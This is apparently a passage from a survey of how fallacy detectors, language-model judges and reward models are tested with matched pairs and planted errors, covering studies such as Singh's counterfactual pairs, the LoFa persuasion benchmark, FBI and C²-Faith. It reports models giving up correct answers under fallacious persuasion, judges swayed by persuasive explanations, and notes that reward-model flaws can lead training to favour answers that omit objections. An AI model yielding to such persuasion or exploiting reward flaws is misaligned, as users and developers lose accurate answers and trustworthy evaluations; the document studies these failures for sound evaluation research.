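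Finding valid arguments that resemble fallacies is easier than writing them, but the resulting test is less demanding. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a public competition, used Reddit comments of this kind. In a comparison across datasets, *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* reports false positive rates of 16.3% for ordinary valid examples, 26.2% for Touché's and 42.9% for valid examples written to resemble fallacies. Touché also supplied a version of its arguments rewritten to make the reasoning pattern more explicit, which raised the rate to 36.6%.

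### Counterfactually augmented data

One possible remedy is to train the detector on matched pairs, an idea from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to edit film reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa. Workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Counterfactually augmented data is a training set that includes both the originals and the edited copies.

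A simple classifier trained on ordinary reviews learns to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. But an editor who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one has no reason to remove the word "horror". The word then appears once with each label, so the classifier can no longer use it to predict the label. Niven and Kao used the same kind of balancing when they negated claims, but applied it to the test data rather than the training data.

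Kaushik and colleagues tried several ways of training a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word:

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,707 edited reviews | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Both sets together | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| About 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% |

Models trained on both sets did well on both kinds of review, and the last row shows that the extra data alone doesn't explain this. Training on both sets also helped BERT on Amazon product reviews, where its accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original film reviews.

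The second row shows why pairs used for training can't also serve as an independent audit. The 91.2% is a very misleading guide to how well that classifier handles ordinary reviews, even though none of the edited reviews in the test were in its training data. The same pool of editors produced the training and test reviews, and they often made a review positive by inserting words like "great" and "best". BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the editing left traces. A detector trained on matched arguments might likewise learn how their writer tends to break an argument. Holding back some of the pairs for testing wouldn't reveal this, because those pairs would reflect the same habits. The audit needs pairs from a different source, preferably with other kinds of flaws.

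When several features of a text matter but the editors change only a few of them, a model trained on the edited pairs may neglect the others. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this case.

### Adding 703 pairs to the training data

Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, applied this method to fallacies. Singh started with DeBERTa-v3-large, another relative of BERT, trained on the CoCoLoFa comments. Its F1 score on CoCoLoFa's own test set was 86.2%.

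Singh then tested the detector on 150 valid and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit, with some from educational websites. Singh found the Reddit arguments by searching for phrases such as "is this a fallacy?" and lightly paraphrased them. Two annotators labelled 60 of the 300 arguments and agreed on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.77). The detector flagged 96 of the 150 valid arguments, a false positive rate of 64%. Its F1 score was 67.7%, only one point higher than if it had flagged every argument.

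Singh chose about 60% of the valid arguments because they contained words that might trigger a false alarm, such as "experts say" or "therefore", so the 64% is not an estimate of how often the detector would flag valid arguments in everyday use. For example, the detector labelled one of these arguments a fallacy when the writer cited studies showing that exercise is good for the heart as a reason to go to the gym more often.

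Singh had GPT-4 write the training pairs in batches, each aimed at one kind of mistake. For one batch, Singh asked for 30 pairs in which the valid argument explained a proven cause and the fallacious one rested on the assumption that whatever came first was the cause. Singh checked all 703 pairs by hand. Two raters also labelled the 100 arguments in a random sample of 50 pairs and agreed on 84, for a kappa of 0.68. They disagreed on the other 16, so between 8 and 16 of the 50 pairs had at least one doubtful label. That is a lot for examples meant to teach a clear distinction, though fallacy labels are often disputed.

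Singh trained one new detector on the CoCoLoFa comments plus one copy of the pairs, and another on the comments plus three copies of the pairs. The table gives their results on the 300 arguments, including *d*′, which measures how well each detector distinguishes valid arguments from fallacious ones.

| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 84.0% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 0.64 |
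| CoCoLoFa and one copy of the pairs | 100% | 36.0% | 84.7% | About 3 |
| CoCoLoFa and three copies | 95.3% | 26.7% | 85.9% | 2.30 |

The pairs cut the false positive rate from 64% to 26.7% and raised recall, so *d*′ rose sharply. A detector that had only become more reluctant to flag arguments would have caught fewer fallacies. Chance in the choice of arguments can't explain the fall in false positives either, because with 150 valid arguments the margin of error on each rate is at most about 8 percentage points.

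The case for using three copies is weaker. Singh prefers that version because it has fewer false positives, and it made 47 mistakes in total instead of 54, but it missed seven fallacies that the other version caught. Its lower *d*′ suggests that repeating the pairs made the detector less likely to flag arguments, not better at telling good ones from bad. The other version had 100% recall, so its exact *d*′ depends on the adjustment used. Counting one miss in 150 gives 2.83, and counting half a miss gives 3.07. Singh also trained each version only once, and results from models like this can vary between training runs.

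On CoCoLoFa's own test set, F1 rose by only 0.4 points, to 86.6%, so the pairs' effect barely shows in that score.

### What changes within a pair

Singh says the pairs reverse the logic while keeping the topic, structure, length, tone and most of the wording the same, but the published examples don't fit this description. In one pair, the valid argument says a plant died because it spent two weeks in a dark room. The fallacious version says the plant died soon after the writer played a rock song, "so the music must have killed it". The two arguments give different evidence for different causes. The fallacious one is also two words longer, and only it contains the confident phrase "must have".

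In another pair, the valid argument is "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably hungry." The fallacious version keeps the same evidence but concludes "so he must be a terrible guitar player". This pair controls evidence and length better, but the conclusion is different and "probably" has become "must". A detector could separate the two by checking for "must", or by measuring how little food and guitars have to do with each other, without assessing how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

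A stricter set of versions would keep the conclusion and change one thing at a time:

| Edit to the hunger argument | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "12 hours" becomes "12 minutes" | Whether the detector notices that the evidence has become too weak |
| "12 hours" becomes "13 hours" | Whether it reacts to a harmless change |
| "is probably" becomes "must be" | Whether it reacts to confident wording when the evidence is still good |

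The flaws in the pairs undermine Singh's explanation of the result more than the result itself. Singh argues that a model can't separate such pairs by word choice, so it has to learn to judge the reasoning. But the examples show that it could use word choice. The improved detector caught a claim that some vitamins "must have cured me", which uses the same telltale phrase as the plant example, and missed an appeal to pity that has no such phrase. Two examples prove little, but replacing "must have" with "probably" throughout the test set would be an easy check, which Singh doesn't report doing.

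The improvement on the 300 arguments still suggests that the detector learned more than GPT-4's habits, which should have helped little on arguments by Reddit users. These arguments were separate from the training pairs, and Singh kept them out of GPT-4's prompts. The test isn't fully independent of the training data, though, because Singh both checked the pairs and selected the test arguments, and may have had the same idea of a typical fallacy in mind both times.

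The gain may have other causes. Singh describes the pairs as covering CoCoLoFa's eight fallacies, but names personal attacks, straw men, false causes and appeals to emotion as examples, none of which is among the eight, so the higher recall may come partly from training on new kinds of fallacy. The pairs also added hundreds of valid arguments, many presumably containing "because" or "so", which could have reduced false positives even without matching fallacies. Training another detector on the same number of unmatched arguments would show whether the pairing mattered.

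Loose pairs may work well for training, because training data needs variety and a model can learn from examples that differ in several ways at once. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated edited film reviews with larger and more natural changes, which in some settings trained better classifiers than minimal handmade edits did. Test pairs need to be stricter, so in *Towards a Benchmark Dataset for Stress-testing Fallacy Detection Models*, Pothong, Reisert and colleagues (2024) built a small pilot set of minimally different arguments for testing detectors.

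The improved detector's remaining mistakes suggest that it still relied partly on recognising schemes. It tended to mistake reasonable concerns about who funded a study for personal attacks, and well-supported warnings for slippery slopes. It also still missed some arguments in which one event is assumed to have caused another because it came first, even though GPT-4 had written pairs about this fallacy.

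### Careful and simple prompts

Singh also gave the 300 arguments to two Llama models from 2024, neither of which had been trained on the pairs. The careful prompt was an instruction to answer "VALID" for sound reasoning or "FALLACY" for flawed reasoning. The simple prompt was a yes-or-no question about whether the argument had a logical fallacy. A third prompt included four worked examples.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: recall | Llama 3.1 8B: false positives | Llama 3.3 70B: recall | Llama 3.3 70B: false positives |
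|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98.0% | 9.3% | 98.7% | 18.7% |
| Four examples | 98.7% | 20.7% | 99.3% | 34.0% |
| Simple | 98.7% | 54.0% | 100% | 74.0% |

Recall hardly changed across the three prompts, so a test with only fallacious arguments would have made them look equally good. Asking only about fallacies may encourage the model to find one, though results were about as bad when Singh briefly tried a short prompt that offered both "valid" and "fallacy" as answers. The brief definitions in the careful prompt may have helped.

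(Singh's abstract says that F1 fell to between 63% and 72% with the simple prompt. Those figures are actually the accuracies, and the F1 scores were 73.0% and 78.1%.)

Singh concludes that the trained detector is the safer choice because it needs no prompt and users phrase their questions unpredictably. That reasoning holds when people type their own questions into a chatbot, but a company that runs an argument checker can use the same careful prompt for every argument. With such a prompt, the smaller Llama model did better than Singh's detector on both measures, with accuracy of 94.3% versus 84.3%. Today's models are much stronger than either Llama, though nobody appears to have published their false positive rates on these 300 arguments.

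### Resisting a fallacy

A model can recognise a fallacy and still be persuaded by it. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a persuader tried to convince Llama 3.1 70B that Brazil, not Qatar, hosted the 2022 World Cup. The persuader equivocated by repeatedly changing the meaning of "host", first to the country that supplied the spirit of the event and eventually to the one that controlled broadcasting rights. The model called the persuader "a master of semantic pivots", but then agreed that Brazil was the host "in a sense" and changed its answer to Brazil.

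The conversation comes from LoFa, a benchmark that tests whether fallacious arguments can make models switch from correct to wrong answers. It has 1,952 questions with known answers. Each question comes with about ten arguments for a wrong answer, one for each of ten fallacies. The persuader presents each argument in three parts, one at a time.

The test screens out questions on which a change of answer would be hard to interpret:

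1. The model answers the question. If it gets the answer wrong, the trial ends, because there is no correct belief to attack.
2. The persuader states the false claim without giving any reasons. If the model accepts it, the trial ends, because the model has given way without hearing an argument.
3. The persuader presents up to three fallacious arguments and repeats the question after each one. The trial ends if the model switches to a wrong answer.

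Write *V* for the set of trials that pass the first two steps, and *R*ₖ for those in which the model still hasn't given a wrong answer after *k* arguments. Logical fallacy resistance is

LFR@*k* = |*V* ∩ *R*ₖ| / |*V*|.

Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly and keeps its correct answer after the bare claim on 120 of those 150. After three arguments, it still answers 80 of the 120 correctly, answers "don't know" on 10 and answers 30 incorrectly. Its LFR@3 is 90/120, or 75%, because "don't know" counts as resisting. Each model has its own *V*, so two models' scores usually cover different sets of questions.

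Here are some of the LFR@3 scores on one of the four sets of questions, drawn from a collection called Natural Questions:

| Model | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Hasty generalisation | Average of all ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.3% | 81.1% | 71.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9% | 22.5% | 61.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 65.3% | 39.2% | 78.9% | 70.9% |
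| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.2% | 74.0% | 95.7% | 90.4% |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Shen and colleagues ran the GPT tests between May and July 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The larger Llama models resisted better overall but were still weak on equivocation. DeepSeek-V3's lead over GPT-4 depends on the questions. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 averaged 91.1% and DeepSeek-V3 79.2%.

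Shen and colleagues conclude that models cope better with flawed reasoning than with distraction and distortion, but not all their results fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 405B resisted red herrings better than any other fallacy in this set of questions, even though they class red herrings, which change the subject, as distractions. Equivocation and straw men account for much of the pattern.

### Invented facts and missing sound arguments

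LoFa can't show that the fallacies changed the models' answers, because the arguments also contain false evidence. DeepSeek-R1 generated invented facts to support each wrong answer, and the program that wrote the arguments could use them. One question is about the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which is oxygen. The appeal to authority for silicon cites an invented geologist whose team supposedly analysed 10,000 samples and found that silicon makes up 62% of the crust.

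If those results were real, they would be a good reason to doubt the textbook answer. A model that changes its answer may therefore have accepted false evidence and reasoned correctly from it. The second screening step doesn't rule this out, because it tests the model against the bare claim, without the invented evidence.

Results also depend heavily on which model wrote the arguments. GPT-4's resistance to appeals to authority rose from 39.2% to 74.5% on the same questions when GPT-4 wrote the arguments instead of DeepSeek-R1. The type of fallacy was the same, so much of the original weakness must have come from the particular texts. To isolate the effect of the fallacy, a tester could also present the same invented facts in a well-reasoned argument and compare how often the model changes its answer in each case.

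LoFa has no sound arguments for the correct answer either, so it can't distinguish a model that judges arguments well from one that never changes its answer, which would score 100%. It also discards the questions a model initially gets wrong, which could distinguish these models. A model that answers that silicon is the most abundant element should change its answer when given accurate measurements, and a matched test would check whether it does.

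## Language model judges given answers with planted errors

A fallacy detector only has to classify an argument as flawed or not. A language model judge usually gives an overall mark, so it must also weigh each flaw's severity. Developers rely on these marks to compare AI systems, and a judge that misses errors can rank them incorrectly.

Researchers can test a judge by planting errors in good answers and checking whether the marks fall. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) presented an early large test of this kind, called FBI, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. The judges they tested are now out of date, but the same problems appear in newer ones.

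### The FBI test

GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 questions and then rewrote its answers to produce 2,400 altered versions. Of these, 1,884 contain a planted error from one of 22 categories, which cover facts, reasoning, following instructions and long-form writing. The other 516 are neutral edits, such as paraphrases, that should not lower the score.

Seventeen graduate students checked the planted errors. They saw the original and altered answers with the differences highlighted, along with GPT-4-Turbo's explanation of why the change was an error, and accepted an edit only if they agreed that the altered answer deserved a lower mark. This caught faulty edits. But people who have just been shown an error may overestimate how serious it is, and the model judges were not given the highlighting.

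GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the judges, and it judged answers in three ways. When it marked answers one at a time, an error counted as missed if the altered answer's mark was no lower than the original's. When it compared the two versions in both orders, an error counted as missed if it didn't choose the original both times, and when it marked the altered version with the original as a reference, if it gave a perfect mark. The table gives the share of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed in ten of the categories.

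| Planted error | Example | Marked alone | Compared in pairs | Marked against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but wrong fact | "electricity" becomes "magnetism" | 51% | 39% | 1% |
| Wrong name | "Poland" becomes "London" | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Wrong number | "1987" becomes "1887" | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Fact reversed | "will have" becomes "won't have" | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Fact removed | A key fact disappears | 64% | 87% | 52% |
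| Wrong calculation | 2 + 3 = 6 | 23% | 27% | 4% |
| Number miscopied | A figure no longer matches the question | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Wrong formula | πr² becomes 2πr | 22% | 33% | 1% |
| Wrong units | The answer uses the wrong unit | 21% | 48% | 13% |
| Wrong final answer | The working is right but the reported result is not | 44% | 34% | 1% |

GPT-4-Turbo missed 54% of factual errors when it marked answers alone, but only 25% of reasoning errors. One likely reason is that a judge can check arithmetic from the text, while spotting a wrong date requires outside knowledge. Lack of knowledge can't explain every miss, though. GPT-4-Turbo also missed 44% of the cases where the working led to one result and the answer reported another, even though the text alone was enough to reveal the error.

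The removed facts are the closest match to the bike lane argument with the missing comparison. In pairs, GPT-4-Turbo reliably preferred the complete answer only 13% of the time. Even with the original in front of it, it gave a perfect mark to about half of the answers that had lost a fact. (Losing a fact makes an answer less complete, but not always unsound.)

The reference made the other errors much easier to catch because it made the task more like finding the differences between two texts. That is little help with most arguments, because nobody has a correct version to compare them with.

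Other judges did worse than GPT-4-Turbo when marking answers on their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of factual errors, Claude 3 Opus 84% and Llama 3 70B 95%. They missed 41%, 47% and 71% of reasoning errors, respectively. Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that judges missed over half the errors on average, even with the best models and methods. That slightly overstates the share GPT-4-Turbo missed, which was about 48% of all 1,884 errors when it marked answers on their own and 21% when it had a reference.

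When the judge compared answers in pairs, most of its failures were ties or choices that changed with the order of the answers. For the factual errors, GPT-4-Turbo gave 476 usable pairs of verdicts. It chose the original both times in 278, called both answers correct in 68, changed its choice when the order changed in 128, and chose the false version both times in two. Its accuracy is 58% if ties and reversals count as failures and 99% if they are left out.

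The exception was the category in which the altered answer rested on a new, mistaken assumption about what the user wanted. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the altered answer to the original in 65 of these 81 cases, perhaps because the added assumption made it look more thorough.

### Strict prompts and harmless edits

Doddapaneni and colleagues also varied the instructions for marking answers one at a time. They found that GPT-4-Turbo caught fewer errors with a detailed marking guide, or rubric, than with a simple prompt. The results for the harmless edits change how this finding should be interpreted.

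| Prompt | Factual errors caught | Reasoning errors caught | Harmless edits that changed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 33% | 78% | 17% |
| Score with explanation | 46% | 75% | 29% |
| Explanation, score and rubric | 27% | 67% | 4% |
| The same, for one named quality | 24% | 63% | 3% |

With a rubric, GPT-4-Turbo's scores hardly moved for harmless changes either. For factual errors, *d*′, which measures how well a judge separates errors from harmless changes, was about 0.5 with the simple prompts and above 1.1 with the rubrics. So the rubrics may have made the judge less likely to change its mark at all, rather than worse at telling the two apart. The rubrics also allowed only three marks, which makes ties more likely, and a five-mark scale helped a little. These values of *d*′ are rough, because the harmless edits came from every type of question and many of them reworded an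 entire answer.

Harmless edits can also show that a judge that catches almost every error is just very reluctant to award full marks. With a reference, Llama 3 70B missed only 1% of factual errors and 5% of reasoning errors, but it gave a perfect mark to only 13% of the harmless versions.

### Errors that judges described but did not penalise

Most judges in FBI wrote an explanation before giving a score, and some explanations mentioned an error that the score did not reflect. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo search GPT-4-Turbo's explanations for errors that GPT-4-Turbo had apparently missed.

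| | Errors missed in the score | Missed errors where the explanation mentioned a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 260 | 21 (8%) |
| Reasoning | 124 | 47 (38%) |

In more than a third of the missed reasoning errors, the judge may have noticed the problem but decided that it didn't matter, or failed to lower the mark for it. With factual errors, it usually didn't mention any mistake. The two failures need different remedies. A developer could tell the judge to take off a mark for each mistake it lists, but this won't help with mistakes it doesn't list.

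The counts are probably a little high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked for any reported mistake, not specifically the planted one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is stricter and counts an explanation only if it identifies the planted error. An explanation that names some other fault, or merely states that one answer is more accurate, does not count.

A scoring formula can also pass an answer even when the judge has found an error in it. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that it scores as unreliable. Its language model judge flagged a planted error in how a query combined the data in 58 cases, but 11 of those answers still passed. The flag lowered only one part of a weighted average, and the other parts could keep the total above the pass mark.

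### Chaotic reasoning

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges for 12 biases, including fallacy oversight, which means ignoring bad reasoning when the final answer is right. Its example is close to a matched pair. Both answers correctly conclude that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but one argues that 0.8 is greater than 0.11, while the other argues fallaciously that 3.8 is greater because it has fewer digits.

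The test itself used much less subtle errors. For each of 500 maths and science questions, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer, and a judge chose between them. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the better answer to make its logic "completely chaotic", and the judge compared this version with the same worse answer. The robustness rates ranged from 91.7% for ChatGPT to 98.5% for Claude 3.5, with GPT-4o at 98.4%.

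It is hard to know what these rates mean, because Ye and colleagues describe the scoring in two incompatible ways. Their formula for the robustness rate is

RR = (number of pairs in which the judge's choice stays the same) / (number of pairs),

and they treat a higher rate as better. That makes sense for most of their biases, where the edit shouldn't affect the choice. In their appendix, however, they explain that for fallacy oversight a *changed* choice counts as correct, since the chaotic answer should now lose. If they scored the test that way, GPT-4o noticed the chaos nearly every time. If they applied the general formula, it went on choosing the chaotic answer nearly every time.

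Even the favourable reading would show little about how the judge handles small flaws. The judge never compared the sound answer with a broken version of the same answer, and an argument whose logic is chaotic throughout has many other signs of poor quality.

### One broken step in a solution

Mathematical solutions allow a more precise test because people can label each step. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. In each one, a language model replaced a step near the middle with a version that looked plausible on its own but didn't follow from the earlier steps. For example, "5! = 120" became "4! = 24". The new statement is true, so a judge has to detect that it is about the wrong number.

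In one task, judges received the solution up to a certain step and assessed whether that step followed. In another, they received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step:** broken steps caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| **One step:** sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
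| **Whole solution:** broken solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| **Whole solution:** sound solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| **Whole solution:** right step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

All three judges caught the change in 79.8% of cases in the single-step task, which is much better than the FBI results. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest catch rate but also flagged nearly three times as many sound steps as the others. *d*′ works out at 2.15 for both DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 and at 2.66 for o4-mini, so DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more changes than GPT-4.1 because it flagged steps more readily.

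Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the judges could raise the catch rate above 98%. But if the combination flagged every step that any one judge flags, it would flag at least 29.6% of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many.

The judges were much less reliable with whole solutions, partly because a longer text offers more chances for a false alarm. The typical solution had 13 steps. A judge that checked each step separately and wrongly flagged 10% of sound steps would flag about 75% of sound solutions, if its mistakes were independent. The real judges flagged between 40% and 55%. When they flagged a broken solution, they often blamed the wrong step, usually one before the error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) similarly reports that models did very well at guessing whether a proof was correct but significantly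 worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

This matters for anyone who wants to use a judge's comments as feedback. If an essay gets a lower mark because of a flaw in the fourth paragraph, the student will not learn much from a comment that places the flaw in the second.

The steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught. It caught 93% to 95% of changes that swapped a number or an operator, compared with 81% of changes that reworded a good part of the step, of which there were only 37. Arguments in ordinary prose have few symbols to check, so flaws in them may well be harder to catch than these results suggest. Some of the misses may not be real, however, since Mittal and Arike acknowledge that the quality of the replacements varied.

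### Missing steps

In the third task in *C²-Faith*, the judges scored how complete a solution was, from 0 to 4, after 10% to 70% of its middle steps were removed. All three scored the solutions too high. With 70% of those steps gone, their average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3, while the reference scores averaged 2.2. Their scores also correlated only weakly with the reference scores, at most 0.33, so the judges were poor even at ranking the solutions by completeness.

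The reference scores need some caution because they came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the three judges, although it had the full solution and a list of the missing steps when it produced them. A gap in a solution is also not always a flaw, since a competent reader can fill in some of the algebra. Still, GPT-4-Turbo had the same weakness with removed facts in FBI, and a much newer model, GPT-5.5, has made a similar mistake. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's verdicts on mathematical answers with those of a strict checking program. The researchers settled 34 disagreements and found that GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted the answer in ten of them. Eight of those ten responses stopped in the middle of the reasoning and never gave a final answer.

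GPT-5.5 otherwise marked that sample better than the program did. In 18 of the 34 cases, the answer was correct but the program failed to recognise it, and in six others the reference answer was defective.

### Judges in late 2026

The most recent tests use more realistic settings. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (November 2026), eight models played the judge in a court case. One lawyer's submission contained a planted error, but the correct record was also available. The models adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), and three models accounted for 81 of those.

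The models rarely pointed out the error, though. With an ordinary prompt, they named and rejected it in 9% of rulings on average. Claude Opus 5 did so in 53%, and no other model did it routinely. A prompt that stated the judge's obligation raised the average to 25% and Claude Opus 5's rate to 84%. GLM-5.3 went from 3% to 24%, while two of the models didn't improve.

The low adoption rate means that current judges can reach the right verdict despite a planted error. The models may have done so by remembering the real case rather than by checking the submission against the record. They also might not lower the quality score, since a judge that silently works around a mistake may still give full marks to the lawyer who made it.

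*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), also from November, shows the opposite problem. Seven models reviewed answers that cited clauses from documents, some of them out of date. The test matched the faulty answers with 42 correct ones. Even when given both versions of the clause and a note of its status, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 37 of the 42 correct answers, while the small Qwen 2.5 7B flagged two. In a test with only faulty answers, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had a large advantage from flagging nearly everything.

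But most of its objections to the correct answers (44 of 55) were not about whether the clause was still valid. Some may have been fair criticisms of other aspects of the answers. In a planted-error test, the original answer counts as flawless, but a capable judge may find real faults in it that the designer missed.

### Plausible explanations

The answers in these tests usually come with reasoning, and fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer seem more acceptable. In their October 2026 experiment on images, Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made the 14 judges more lenient on average but did not clearly change how well the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones.

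Plain justifications swayed the judges about as much as arguments written to persuade. They reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats. Across the techniques, how rhetorical an argument sounded did not correlate with how much it affected the judges.

The effect depended on whether the explanation supported the particular answer. Generic text made judges slightly more likely to reject, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 much more likely to reject. So the judges could detect an irrelevant explanation, but they were worse at checking a relevant one against the image. When shown an explanation, a judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

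The averages combine very different results from individual models. The open-source judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding a plain explanation raised the rate for two newer models, from 61.5% to 67.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1% to 38.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments depended little on the content of the explanations. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem themselves first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

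### Are planted errors too easy?

Language models wrote most of the errors described so far, often under instructions to make one kind of mistake. These errors may leave traces in the wording, and they may be simpler than the mistakes that people and AI systems make naturally. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for made-up claims in AI output, warns that success on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

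The database study supports this worry. Its system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors of the kinds its language model checks were meant to catch, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own. Even the higher figures overstate how well the system detects errors, because it had already withheld between a third and two-fifths of the same answers before the errors were planted. Its rate for real wrong answers was therefore not far above its rate for correct ones. The planted errors came from the same checklist that the checks were built around, which probably explains part of the gap between planted and real errors.

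*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found a similar pattern for automatic paper reviewers, all of which did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Judges can also miss almost all real errors. In one part of *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it assessed, excluding steps by Llama 3.1 70B.

Yet *EngTrace* also shows why researchers still plant errors. Its labelled responses contained almost no examples of a conceptual mistake behind a correct final answer, so *EngTrace* had to create some. It changed one digit in 60 responses and misstated a rule or formula in another 60 without changing any digits. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and did not flag the original version.

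### Marking students' work

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on human mistakes. They collected 224 answers that high school students had given to 14 exam problems. Language models of varying ability then wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems while posing as students. Experts and four language model judges marked both sets, using the same marking guide for each problem. The table shows how often each judge's mark differed from the experts' mark by at least two points.

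| Judge | Solutions by language models | Solutions by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work, although DeepSeek-V3.2's gap is small enough to be due to chance. Ambiguous marking guides can't explain the judges' large errors, because when a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, the two human marks were identical for 82% of them and never differed by two points or more.

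The judges were often too lenient. Mao and colleagues looked at the 64 student answers that Gemini 3 Pro had marked most inaccurately. In 26, the main problem was that the model mishandled the severity of an error, often giving partial credit that the guide didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Asking Gemini to verify the work first raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%.

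Students' answers are messier than those of language models, so the judges may have been reacting to style. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had badly mismarked and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. After the rewrite, the marks for 88.9% of the answers were still at least two points off, and only 2.8% of the answers got the right mark.

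Messy presentation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for these failures, and it may matter even less than the figures suggest. Marks can vary from one run to the next, and all 72 answers were chosen because the judge had failed on them, so a few would probably have received better marks if it had marked the unedited versions again. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary cases, because only the worst ones were rewritten.

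Mao and colleagues suspect that the students' reasoning was less familiar to the judges. They measured how well a small language model could predict the next step in passages that contained errors. The average score was 0.11 for students' passages and 0.33 for language models' passages, on a scale where 1 would mean that the model was certain of part of the next step. The language models' mistakes also fell into tighter clusters of similar errors. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since nobody tested whether the judges did worse on the less predictable answers within each set.

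*RealMath-Eval* compares human errors with errors that language models made on their own, so it does not directly compare planted errors with natural ones. It matters here because language models now write most planted errors and often the text around them. An audit that uses errors written by language models may be a fair guide to how a judge will mark the work of other AI systems, but it is likely to be too optimistic about a judge that marks students' essays.

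### Building audits around real mistakes

The share of planted errors that a judge catches is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of real errors it will catch. A low share is more informative than a high one, because a judge that misses simple, artificial mistakes can hardly be trusted to catch subtler ones. There may be exceptions, since a single changed digit could be harder to spot than a real misunderstanding that affects every line of an answer.

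Real mistakes alone are not enough either, because essays by different students also differ in spelling, length and much else.

A designer can get some of the benefits of both by starting from a real mistake and repairing it. Suppose a student's essay credits the bike lanes with reducing injuries because injuries fell after the city built them, but doesn't consider what happened elsewhere. An expert could replace one clause with accurate figures showing that injuries stayed level on matched streets. The unsound version would then contain the student's real mistake, and the two versions would still differ only by a small edit.

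This won't work for every mistake. Some students misunderstand a problem from the start, and no small edit can correct the rest of their answer. An audit should also include some of these answers, marked by experts, and report their results separately from those for the matched pairs.

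## Reward models tested on correctness and style at once

A judge that overlooks a gap in a student's proof gives one answer too high a mark. The same weakness in a reward model can do more damage, because developers train other models to raise its scores. The language model in training writes many answers, the reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and training adjusts the language model to increase the average score,

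E[*r*(*x*, *y*)].

This process can even make unsound answers more common. If confident wording raises the score, and answers sound more confident when they leave out objections, training will favour leaving them out, although no developer meant to reward that.

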